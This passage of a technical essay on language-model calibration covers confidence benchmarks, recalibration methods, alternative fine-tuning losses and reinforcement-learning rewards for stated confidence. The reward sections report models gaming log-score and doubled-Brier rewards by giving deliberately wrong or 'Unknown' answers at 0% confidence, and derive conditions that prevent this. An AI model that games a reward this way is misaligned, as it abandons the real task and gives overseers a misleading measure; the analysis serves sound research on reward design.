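Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions without access to documents, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was about the same, so a developer who looked only at that score would miss the increase in incorrect answers.

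Independent tests fill some of the gap. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and scored them by the mean squared error of their stated confidence, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest error, 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest, 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected error of someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence.

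That baseline is a misleading test of calibration. A calibrated model with confidence p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.1875 at 25% but 0.25 at 50%. A model that is always 50% confident and right half the time therefore scores worse than random guessing, even though it is right twice as often. An error above 0.25, like Flash-Lite's, does show miscalibration, because a calibrated model's expected error is never higher than that.

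*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on reading values from charts and on 41 harder questions about a folder of financial documents, most of which were irrelevant to any given question.

| Model | Correct on charts | Mean stated confidence on charts | Error rate on the document questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% | 22.1% |
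| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% | 26.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% | 32.5% |

On the charts, only Gemini was clearly overconfident, and Fable and Qwen were underconfident. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence closely matched its accuracy, but this could be because its stated confidence is about 98% for everything and the charts were easy. Sánchez reports that on the document questions, models' stated confidence was the same whether their answers were right or wrong. The set of questions is small, and an audit found that several of the study's conclusions depended on how the software graded answers.

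In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked for forecasts on a much harder task. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave a probability for each. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly posed, which left 87. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it settled only nine of the 87, or 10.3%.

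| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The forecasts were far too high, but they still tended to rank solved problems above unsolved ones (AUROC 0.714). Of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, 24% were solved, compared with 7% of the rest. These percentages are rough because there were only nine successes, some of which shared a proof strategy. The forecasts were also made before work started, and may be harder to get right than confidence in a finished answer.

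### Dividing by a temperature

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides each possible answer's logit (the network's output before the softmax) by a temperature T. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The developer chooses the T that gives the best log score on a set of questions with known answers, then uses it for all later questions.

In the earlier word-problem example, reward training with a penalty turned a belief of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into (0.975, 0.024, 0.001). Dividing the logits by 4.54 gives (0.600, 0.266, 0.134), which is close to the original. Dividing by 4.54 also works fairly well for the stronger belief in that example, which training had raised from 90% to 99.998%. The division lowers it to 86%.

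This works because the two inflated probabilities were still different. If training had pushed both to 99%, with the remainder split in the same way, every temperature T would give both questions the same confidence. For yes/no questions, applying a single temperature never changes the order of the model's confidences, so it can't improve the AUROC. The method assumes that training distorted the model's confidence in roughly the same way on all questions, and that later questions resemble those used to choose T.

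A temperature also can't move a yes/no probability past 50%, so it can't turn ChatGPT's average forecast of 61.7% into 10.3%. Platt scaling, an older method, can also add a constant to the log odds. Subtracting 2.64 from the log odds of every forecast would turn 61.7% into 10.3%, 52.5% into 7% and 82.5% into 25%. These forecasts are much closer to the actual results, and the problems stay in the same order.

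Raising the temperature at which a model generates its answers makes it choose unlikely answers more often. When Cox and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, the improvements in AUROC came with lower accuracy. A developer can avoid this loss of accuracy by using T only to calculate the confidence.

### Borrowing the base model's probabilities

A developer who still has the base model may not need questions with known answers to recalibrate the tuned model. If the base model is calibrated, the probability it assigns to the tuned model's answer estimates the chance that the answer is right. The developer can use that probability directly or choose a temperature that makes the tuned model's confidence match it. Beier Luo and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment, in 2025. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe it as unsupervised.

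When the two models give different answers, matching the tuned model's confidence to the base model's would be a mistake. For example, if the base model gives 60% to 1931 and the tuned model answers 1932, the 60% is confidence in a different answer.

The approach also works only if the base model is as accurate as the tuned one. In the MMLU comparison, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose from 49% to 58% after tuning, so a calibrated base model's confidence would be too low for the tuned model's answers. The problem is probably worse for models trained to reason at length, which can reach answers the base model rarely would. And for most commercial models, only the developer has access to the base version.

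### Probing the network

A probe uses the tuned model's internal activity instead of its outputs. The developer records this activity as the model finishes answering several thousand questions with known answers, then trains the probe to predict whether each answer is right. Training the probe with the log score rewards calibrated probabilities, for the same reason that it does in a base model.

Unlike a temperature, a probe can give different confidences to two answers that the model gives with equal probability. It can separate learned facts from guesses only if the model's internal activity still differs between them. The probe may also pick up less useful patterns, such as chemistry questions being harder than history questions. That would improve its calibration on a similar mix of questions, but it wouldn't show whether the model has learned a particular fact, and the probe could fail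 on a new subject.

### Prompts that rehearse forecasting

Asking a model for a probability assumes that it can still estimate its chance of being right and will report that estimate. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve the model's stated confidence with practice. The model first answers 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and states its confidence each time. The prompt for every later question includes a record of this practice, with the correct answers, the scores, and notes such as "You are currently overconfident." The prompt also asks the model to reason step by step.

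Across four models and three sets of questions, the average ECE was as follows.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an answer and a confidence | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Add the record of practice rounds | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Add step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Add both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Reasoning produced most of the improvement, largely because the models got more answers right. Adding the practice record to reasoning lowered the ECE further but slightly worsened the AUROC. This suggests that the record mainly makes a model less confident in general. The method uses 50 questions with known answers, although Fang and colleagues present it as needing no labelled calibration set.

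They also compared two ways of scoring the practice rounds. One was a version of the log score, in which 99% confidence earned 60 points if right and lost 187 if wrong. The other was a linear score that added c − 0.25 for a right answer and subtracted it for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. The linear score isn't strictly proper, though they describe both scores that way. If the true chance of being right is q, its expected value is (2q − 1)(c − 0.25), so anyone who is more than 50% sure does best to claim the highest confidence allowed. They used the Brier score only to evaluate the results, so the experiment doesn't compare log feedback with Brier feedback.

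The log score gave an ECE only about 0.01 lower, which was within the variation between runs. This is weak evidence about scoring rules, because the models only read their scores, next to a plain statement of whether they had been overconfident. Their weights were not trained on the scores, which would have given them an actual incentive to score well.

### Whether the information is still there

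Llama 2's chat model ranked its answers less well than the base model did, so post-training did more than inflate the probabilities. With a single wording, the chat model's AUROC was 8 to 10 points lower. A temperature, or any other correction of the overall level, would not recover the difference because it would leave the ranking unchanged. Paraphrasing recovered about half of the loss without retraining, so at least part of the missing information was still in the network. The comparison isn't exact, since the two models get different questions right.

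The coin example and the conjecture forecasts also suggest that some information survives tuning. A model that correctly states 70% has kept the figure it was given, even if its simulated flips don't match it. ChatGPT's forecasts were somewhat informative despite being about six times too high on average. Without forecasts from its base model, though, we can't tell whether tuning made the ranking worse.

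Hu and colleagues, however, cite work in which a model's outputs became less varied at each stage of post-training, from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation. This is consistent with lost information, but outputs would also become less varied if the model still distinguished strong answers from weak ones internally and always produced the one it ranked highest.

Recovering information from a tuned model shows that the information survived tuning, but failing to recover it may only mean that the researcher used the wrong method. Of the methods described here, probes come closest to testing whether tuning erased information, because they don't depend on what the model writes. If a probe trained on the tuned model ranked the same answers much less accurately than the same kind of probe trained on its base model, that would be good evidence that information was lost.

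## Changing the loss in supervised fine-tuning

A developer who can retrain a model can also change the loss. Supervised fine-tuning normally uses the log score, which is proper and so already rewards honest token probabilities. Several groups have replaced it anyway, mostly to get better answers. Their replacements differ greatly in how they treat tokens to which the model gave low probability.

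### How strongly each loss reacts to a surprise

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the model gives the correct one a probability p of 0.01. Training adjusts the logits, so what matters is how fast the loss falls as the correct token's logit rises. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, give a formula for any loss f(p) that depends only on p:

push on the correct logit = −f′(p) × p(1 − p)

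Under the softmax, raising a token's logit raises its probability p at the rate p(1 − p). A loss's push on the logit is this rate times the size of the loss's slope in p. The log loss, −ln p, has a slope of −1/p, which cancels the p and leaves a push of 1 − p, or 0.99 when p = 0.01. The two-outcome Brier loss is 2(1 − p)², so its push is 4p(1 − p)², or about 0.04. The loss −p, which is the linear score with its sign reversed, has a constant slope of −1, so its push is p(1 − p), or about 0.01.

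| Probability of the correct token | Log loss | Brier loss | −p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.324 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.036 | 0.090 |

If training repeated this one example in small steps of equal size, raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 would take about five times as long with the Brier loss as with the log loss, and 19 times as long with −p. Real training programs rescale their updates, so a token's weight relative to other tokens matters more than these differences in speed. Under the log loss, a token at 0.01 counts about ten times as much as a token at 0.9. Under the Brier loss they count about equally, and under −p the token at 0.9 counts nine times as much.

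Whether a strong push towards a surprising token is desirable depends on why the token was surprising. A model needs a strong push to learn a fact it gave low probability, but the log loss pushes just as hard towards a mistake, and a single example isn't enough to tell which of the two it contains.

The table also shows how the linear score's impropriety affects training. Suppose one token is correct 90% of the time and the model already gives it a probability of 0.9. Under the Brier loss, that token gets a push of 0.036 in 90% of cases, and the other token gets a push of 0.324 in the remaining 10%. Each push averages 0.032 over all cases, so the probability stays at 0.9. The log loss also balances, with averages of 0.09 each. Under the linear loss, −p, the averages are 0.081 and 0.009, so the probability keeps rising towards 1.

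### Brier and spherical losses on each token

Shao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on English–German translation, English–French translation and news summaries, scoring each token with the log, Brier or spherical score. On all three tasks, models trained with the log score learned fastest and performed best, while those trained with the Brier score learned slowest and performed worst. Shao and colleagues suggest that the log score's larger early gradients helped, and that the training settings favoured it because earlier researchers had chosen them for log-score training. The first explanation is plausible because an untrained model with 32,000 tokens gives each a probability of about 0.00003. At that probability, the gradient on the correct token's logit has a size of nearly 1 under the log loss and about 0.00006 under the Brier loss.

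Fine-tuning worked better. Shao and colleagues started training models with the log score and finished with another score, without increasing the total number of steps. They also fine-tuned two larger models, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, on 52,000 examples of instructions and replies. The translation results below are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations.

| Model and task | Log | Brier | Spherical |
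|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, English to German | 27.6 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Small model, English to French | 41.9 | 42.5 | 42.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, average of four tasks | 17.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-13B, average of four tasks | 20.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |

These scores provide little evidence about honesty. The translations came from beam search, which looks for high-probability text, so the test barely depends on how a model treats less likely continuations. And on English–German, the models' log score fell significantly during fine-tuning with the Brier or spherical score, even as those two scores improved.

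Proper scores can conflict in this way because a real model never reaches their shared optimum. Suppose one word comes next 80% of the time and 20 others come next 1% of the time each. Forecast A gives the common word a probability of 0.80, ten of the rare words 0.0199 each and the other ten 0.0001 each. Forecast B gives the common word 0.70 and every rare word 0.015. A's expected Brier score is 0.002 below the maximum and B's is 0.011 below, so A is better by the Brier score. B is better by the log score, because its expected score is 0.026 below the maximum and A's is 0.392 below. A network that can't get every probability right will therefore be less accurate on rare words if it is trained with the Brier loss instead of the log loss.

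Shao and colleagues encountered this weakness when they trained models to reserve a little probability for every token, a common way to prevent overconfidence. They added a log penalty for tokens whose probability fell too low, which raised the average BLEU score on ten smaller translation tasks from 33.8 to 34.5.

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) later used the Brier score to evaluate models that can generate text but can't report its probability. The method draws two samples from the model, adds 1 for each that matches the real text, and subtracts 1 if the samples match each other. The average is the Brier score plus 1. Over the training of ordinary models, a metric built from this estimate had a correlation of −0.966 with cross-entropy. The two scores can therefore agree closely while a model trains on one of them and still diverge when a developer switches to training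 on the other.

*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-2, a small early model, with the Brier loss and with the log loss. On a test of how closely generated text resembles human text, where 1 is best, the model scored 0.49 with the Brier loss and about 0.50 with the log loss. The paper's main proposal, randomly inserting synonyms into the text the model reads, raised both scores to nearly 0.7, a far larger effect than changing the loss.

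*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026) found that the Brier loss produced more fluent text than cross-entropy, as judged by another language model, with the same starting models and amount of further training. These models start from random noise and refine a whole passage at once. They average the numerical representations of possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so the squared error in the probabilities directly limits the error in that average.

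### The loss −p

Many researchers now use −p to teach models to reason. It is also called dynamic fine-tuning, which *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) describes as multiplying each token's log loss by the model's probability for that token. The training program treats that probability as a constant, so the push becomes p × (1 − p), the same as for −p.

Li, Qiu and colleagues compared the loss −p with the log loss on tasks that differed in how familiar the examples were to the model before fine-tuning.

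| Task and model | Average probability of training tokens | Accuracy, log loss | Accuracy, −p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Unfamiliar text puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2% | 0.0% |

In mathematics, a log loss that skipped every token with a probability below 0.2 did about as well as −p, reaching 38.2%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from ignoring low-probability tokens. When a model is already good at the subject, these tokens are often quirks of the writer. In the puzzles, nearly every token had a low probability, so −p left the model with almost nothing to learn from.

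Sharpening can also raise accuracy directly. Suppose a solution is 400 tokens long and an honest model has a 0.5% chance at each token of making an error that ruins the solution. About 13% of its samples would be free of such errors. A model that always chose the most likely token would make none, as long as the most likely token was always right. A developer could get much of this benefit by lowering the sampling temperature, without changing the weights.

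*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that the advantage of −p disappears as the example solutions get longer. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, for single samples at temperature 1.

| Average length of examples | Qwen3-4B, log | Qwen3-4B, −p | Qwen2.5-7B, log | Qwen2.5-7B, −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 426 tokens | 22.8% | 37.4% | 19.9% | 33.9% |
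| 1,337 tokens | 42.8% | 44.1% | 39.2% | 39.6% |
| 9,062 tokens | 45.6% | 40.5% | 46.4% | 17.0% |

The longest examples contain many words such as "wait" and "alternatively" that mark a change of course. Yu and colleagues argue that these changes are hard to predict, so models learn them poorly under −p. They also suggest that models trained with −p fail to learn when to stop. This is consistent with Qwen2.5-7B's answers, which averaged about 29,000 tokens under −p and 14,000 under the log loss. But Qwen3-4B's answers were only half as long under −p as under the log loss. For both models, replacing the shortest examples with medium ones and keeping the log loss helped more than keeping the shortest examples and switching to −p.

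Li, Qiu and colleagues measure success in their theoretical analysis by the chance that a sampled token is correct, which is the linear score again. This is a reasonable goal if someone wants one good answer, but not if they want honest probabilities. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) connects dynamic fine-tuning to reinforcement learning and finds that dynamic fine-tuning can make a model drift from its starting distribution, which destabilises training.

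There is little direct evidence on how −p affects a language model's calibration. Results from Yu and colleagues show signs of sharpening. With the medium-length examples, −p raised the single-sample accuracy of Qwen3-4B by 1.3 points and of Qwen2.5-7B by 0.4 points, but lowered pass@16 by about 7 points for both. For two other models, pass@16 changed by a point or less. Fewer distinct attempts would produce this pattern, but these results don't show whether the models' confidence still matched their accuracy.

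A developer can give some positions more weight and still train the model toward the true probabilities, as long as the weight doesn't depend on which token came next. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* also describes entropy-adaptive fine-tuning, which gives more weight to positions where the model's forecast is spread over many tokens. If the training program treats that weight as a constant, it scales the gradients for every possible next token equally, so they still balance at the true probabilities. Dynamic fine-tuning upsets this balance because it gives likely tokens more weight than unlikely ones at the same position.

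### Training a model to state its confidence

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use a different loss to train the number a model writes. The model answers a question and then writes "Confidence:" followed by a percentage from 0 to 100. The training program reads the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each percentage i, and sets y to 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The loss, which they call the tokenised Brier score, is

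the sum of qᵢ (y − i/100)² over all percentages

This is the squared error of the written number, averaged over the numbers the model might write. Suppose the answer has a 70% chance of being right. A model that always writes 70% has an expected loss of 0.21. One that writes 40% half the time and 100% the other half has an expected loss of 0.30, even though its numbers also average 70%. The loss is linear in the probabilities qᵢ, so the best policy puts all its probability on the percentage closest to the true chance. Concentrating the probability this way is useful here because the user sees only the written number, not the model's probability of writing it.

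Under ordinary log loss, if the training examples had "100%" after right answers and "0%" after wrong ones, a model that was 70% confident in its answer would do best to put 70% probability on "100%" and 30% on "0%". Those token probabilities would match its confidence, but a user would only ever see "100%" or "0%". The tokenised Brier score treats the tokens as numbers, so "70%" counts as closer to "100%" than "0%" does.

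Li, Wu and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions that require several steps of reasoning, then tested them on new questions from the same source and on four other datasets. The averages over all five test sets are as follows.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
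| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

AUROC rose too, so the training did more than lower every confidence score. The improvement was uneven, though. Llama's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 on the kind of question it was trained on, but only from 0.147 to 0.139 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions with unstated reasoning steps. Qwen's ECE on school mathematics didn't change.

What the models learned carried over to other ways of expressing confidence. When Llama had to say "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a percentage, its average AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.572 without the training. Li, Wu and colleagues also trained Llama to judge answers from GPT-4o, whose weights they couldn't change. Llama's confidence in those answers had an average ECE of 0.097, against 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

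ConfTuner pairs each training question with a record of whether the model itself answered it correctly, which ordinary examples lack. The loss then turns that record into a useful number.

### When the examples are wrong

Replacing the log loss with another proper loss changes which errors a model makes with limited data and capacity, but it doesn't change the target probabilities. If those are wrong, someone has to correct the training examples.

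*Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (Sarkar, 2026) shows this with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Sarkar replaced 40% of the training labels with random wrong ones but tested the networks on correct labels. A network whose confidence matched the label frequencies in its training data would be only about 60% confident even in a digit it recognised easily.

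| Loss | Proper? | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Yes | 91.5% | 0.391 |
| A quadratic score related to the Brier score | Yes | 92.1% | 0.350 |
| Mean absolute error | No | 92.6% | 0.028 |

Mean absolute error is 2(1 − p), which has the same effect as −p. The improper loss gave by far the best calibration because it sharpened the forecasts towards the most common label, which was still the right one. It would have done the same if 40% of the digits had been truly ambiguous, and its near-certainty would then have been false. When most of the examples repeat the same mistake, sharpening makes the model more confident in that mistake.

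A developer who knows how the errors arose can correct for them and keep a proper loss. Suppose 40% of the labels in a ten-digit dataset are each replaced with a random wrong digit. If a given digit has probability t of being correct, it appears as the label with probability 0.6t + 0.044(1 − t), so an observed 60% corresponds to a true probability of 1. Nobody knows the error rate in ordinary text this precisely, so the developer has to check or replace the examples.

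Ordinary log loss works well when the examples do follow the right distribution. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on requests for a random number from a stated distribution. One version trained the models on numbers drawn from that distribution, and the other on the exact probability of every possible next token. Both typically reduced the distance between the requested distribution and the models' samples by a factor of two to four, including for kinds of distribution that were not in the training set. With equal numbers of updates, the results of the two versions were statistically indistinguishable. Some models became worse at arithmetic. Producing random numbers on request is also a different skill from knowing when an answer is likely to be right.

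*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) comes closer to testing that second skill, using language models to predict users' next "like" in Luxembourgish data. An 8-billion-parameter model was more accurate than a 3-billion-parameter one but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.200 against 0.165. Fine-tuning on what users had actually liked closed the gap between the larger model's average confidence and its accuracy.

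Fine-tuning on good examples keeps a model's probabilities accurate only where the examples contain information about them. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measured models' stated confidence on questions about common misconceptions before and after fine-tuning on other tasks. In one case, standard fine-tuning raised the mean squared error of that confidence by 14.7 points, and adjusting the size of the training steps according to the loss reduced the increase to 9.1. If the examples never state a confidence, the log loss does not penalize a model for stating its confidence inaccurately. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that how well a model's confidence separated good answers from bad could also change sharply from one pass through the training data to the next. A developer who chooses when to stop by accuracy alone may therefore end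 up with a model whose confidence is much less informative.

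## Rewarding stated confidence with a proper scoring rule

ConfTuner needs a record of whether each of the model's answers was right. Reinforcement learning produces that record anyway, because a program checks every answer. Damani and colleagues use it to reward honest confidence. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers, and then states a probability q that its answer is right. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of q:

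- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right
- −q² if the answer is wrong

At 90% stated confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong answer loses 0.81. The only outcomes are right and wrong, so locality gives no reason to prefer the log score here.

### One reward for two goals

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

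The second term is zero when q = p and lowers the expected reward otherwise, so for any given answer the model does best to state its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so it also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

This means a model has nothing to gain from giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. The model would be perfectly calibrated, but it would earn 0, less than the expected reward for an honest attempt with any chance of success.

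In the word-problem example, the model's beliefs in answers A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its best policy under RLCR is to answer A every time and state 60%, for an expected reward of 0.36. Answering B and stating 30% would earn 0.09. The answer distribution still collapses onto A, as it does under an ordinary right/wrong reward, but the model now states its doubt. (Other methods score the distribution of sampled answers instead.)

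### How the log score can reward wrong answers

If the log score replaces the squared error, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). Honesty is still the best policy for any given answer. But an honest model now expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is 1 + ln[p/(1 − p)], which is negative until p reaches 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. The expected reward therefore falls from 0 at p = 0 to −0.31 at that point, and doesn't get back to 0 until p is about 0.65.

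| Chance of being right | RLCR | Squared error counted twice | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | −0.080 | −0.225 |
| 0.27 | 0.073 | −0.124 | −0.313 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | −0.193 |
| 0.65 | 0.423 | 0.195 | 0.003 |
| 0.80 | 0.640 | 0.480 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the word problems, a model that answers A and honestly states 60% confidence has an expected reward of −0.07. It would do better to answer "banana" and state 0% confidence, for a reward of 0. The same is true of any question where its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

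The Brier score can also reward deliberate mistakes, as the third column shows. The full Brier score is twice the squared error that RLCR uses. With a bonus of only 1 for correctness, a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward than the best answer whenever the best answer has less than a 50% chance of being correct. A large enough bonus prevents this for any bounded score. Damani and colleagues show that no finite bonus prevents it completely for the log score, although a larger bonus narrows the range of probabilities where it happens.

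They demonstrated the problem with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, or it could give an invalid answer. With the Brier version, it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. With the log version, it gave the invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, which resulted in an accuracy of 0 and a perfect ECE of 0.

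### Conditions for a reward that can't be gamed

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards avoid this problem. The reward is f(q) for a right answer with stated confidence q and g(q) for a wrong one, where f and g can be any smooth functions, so the bonus for correctness can depend on the stated confidence.

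The first condition secures honesty. A model whose answer has probability p expects p f(q) + (1 − p) g(q). For q = p to be the best report, a small change in q must make no difference there, so p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0. This holds at every p when

f′(q) = (1 − q) w(q) and g′(q) = −q w(q)

for some function w. That function must never be negative, or the honest report would be the worst one instead of the best.

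The second condition is that a better answer must never lower an honest model's expected reward. As p rises, that reward changes at the rate f(p) − g(p), because the honest report already maximizes expected reward and the resulting change in stated confidence has no effect to first order. A right answer must therefore earn at least as much as a wrong one given with the same confidence. Since f never falls and g never rises, we only need to check this for confidences close to zero.

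The log version fails the second condition. At a stated confidence of 10%, a right answer earns −1.30 and a wrong one earns −0.11, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward. Under RLCR, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one earns −0.01.

The trouble comes from penalizing low confidence in right answers, not from penalizing overconfidence harshly. One of the safe rewards that Tan and colleagues test gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. Even so, an honest model's expected reward is p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which always rises with p. The log version has an extra term, p ln p, which comes from its penalty for low confidence in right answers and lowers the expected reward for attempting a hard question.

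### Models that gave up

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with these rewards and others. One task was HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed two paragraphs at random from each question, which made the question harder if those paragraphs were relevant. Another task was DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems.

| Reward | Giving up pays below | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium |
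|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 21.0% | 39.4% |
| RLCR | Never | 63.2% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
| Squared error counted twice | 50% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Log score | 65% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Log score divided by 5.3 | 1.3% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 40.6% |

Accuracy stayed close to normal under RLCR. It fell under the two other rewards, which favor giving up when the chance of being right is below 50% for one and 65% for the other. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell proportionally more on hard questions. Models trained with the log version gave about two thirds fewer right answers than usual on easy questions and nine tenths fewer on hard ones. By the end of training, some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

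The last row shows that the log score can work if it counts for much less than correctness. In theory a model could still gain by giving up, but only when its best answer has about a 1% chance of being right. A developer can prevent this by not letting the reward vary with confidence below 0.5%.

The risk also depends on how often a model is unsure. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, the model got about 95% of the easy ones right anyway. Doubling the squared error made almost no difference there, but the log score lowered accuracy on the hard problems from 32.3% to 27.5%.

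Damani and colleagues tried the log version on HotpotQA with a larger model and saw no sign that the model was giving up. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. But their main test may have missed the problem because its questions included all the relevant paragraphs, and a model gains least by giving up on such questions. When Tan and colleagues used HotpotQA with no relevant paragraphs removed, the log version also lost only about one point.

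Satisfying the conditions doesn't guarantee full accuracy after limited training. Training with the safe reward that has the unlimited penalty reached only 22.6% accuracy on the medium DeepMath problems, compared with 39.4% when rewarding correctness alone.

### Exams that penalise mistakes

Kalai and colleagues arrive at related rewards from the way benchmarks grade models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model should always guess. They propose choosing a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) for each wrong answer. Abstaining still earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

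p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is above t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. The incentives are the same if wrong answers earn 0 and abstaining earns 0.75 points.

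Human exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add an "open rubric", meaning that the question includes the grading rule. The model can then guess freely when mistakes carry no penalty and answer more cautiously when the penalty is high. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

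They also tested whether the grading rule affects which techniques look worthwhile. A simple way to reduce false answers is to have the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42 even though the model made fewer mistakes, so a developer who judged by accuracy would have rejected the technique. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the same technique raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30.

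A single threshold teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below that threshold. With t = 0.75, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure behave identically. In a related test, Damani and colleagues gave a model half a point for abstaining during training, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. When they later asked it for its confidence, its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

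Averaging over thresholds fixes this. Suppose a model states a confidence q, and the grader counts the model as answering on every exam whose threshold is below q. Tan and colleagues prove that if the weights on the thresholds are never negative and have a finite total up to any q, the weighted average score is proper, so the model can't raise its expected score by misstating its confidence. If every threshold has a positive weight, the score is strictly proper.

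If all thresholds count equally, a right answer earns q. A wrong one loses the integral of t/(1 − t) from 0 to q, so it earns q + ln(1 − q). This is the safe reward with the unlimited penalty. If the exam with threshold t instead has weight 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². This is the RLCR reward, so RLCR is equivalent to giving a model the exams of Kalai and colleagues at every threshold at once. The log score can't be constructed this way because it would need a weight of 1/t, which has an infinite total near t = 0.

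### Results on and off the training task

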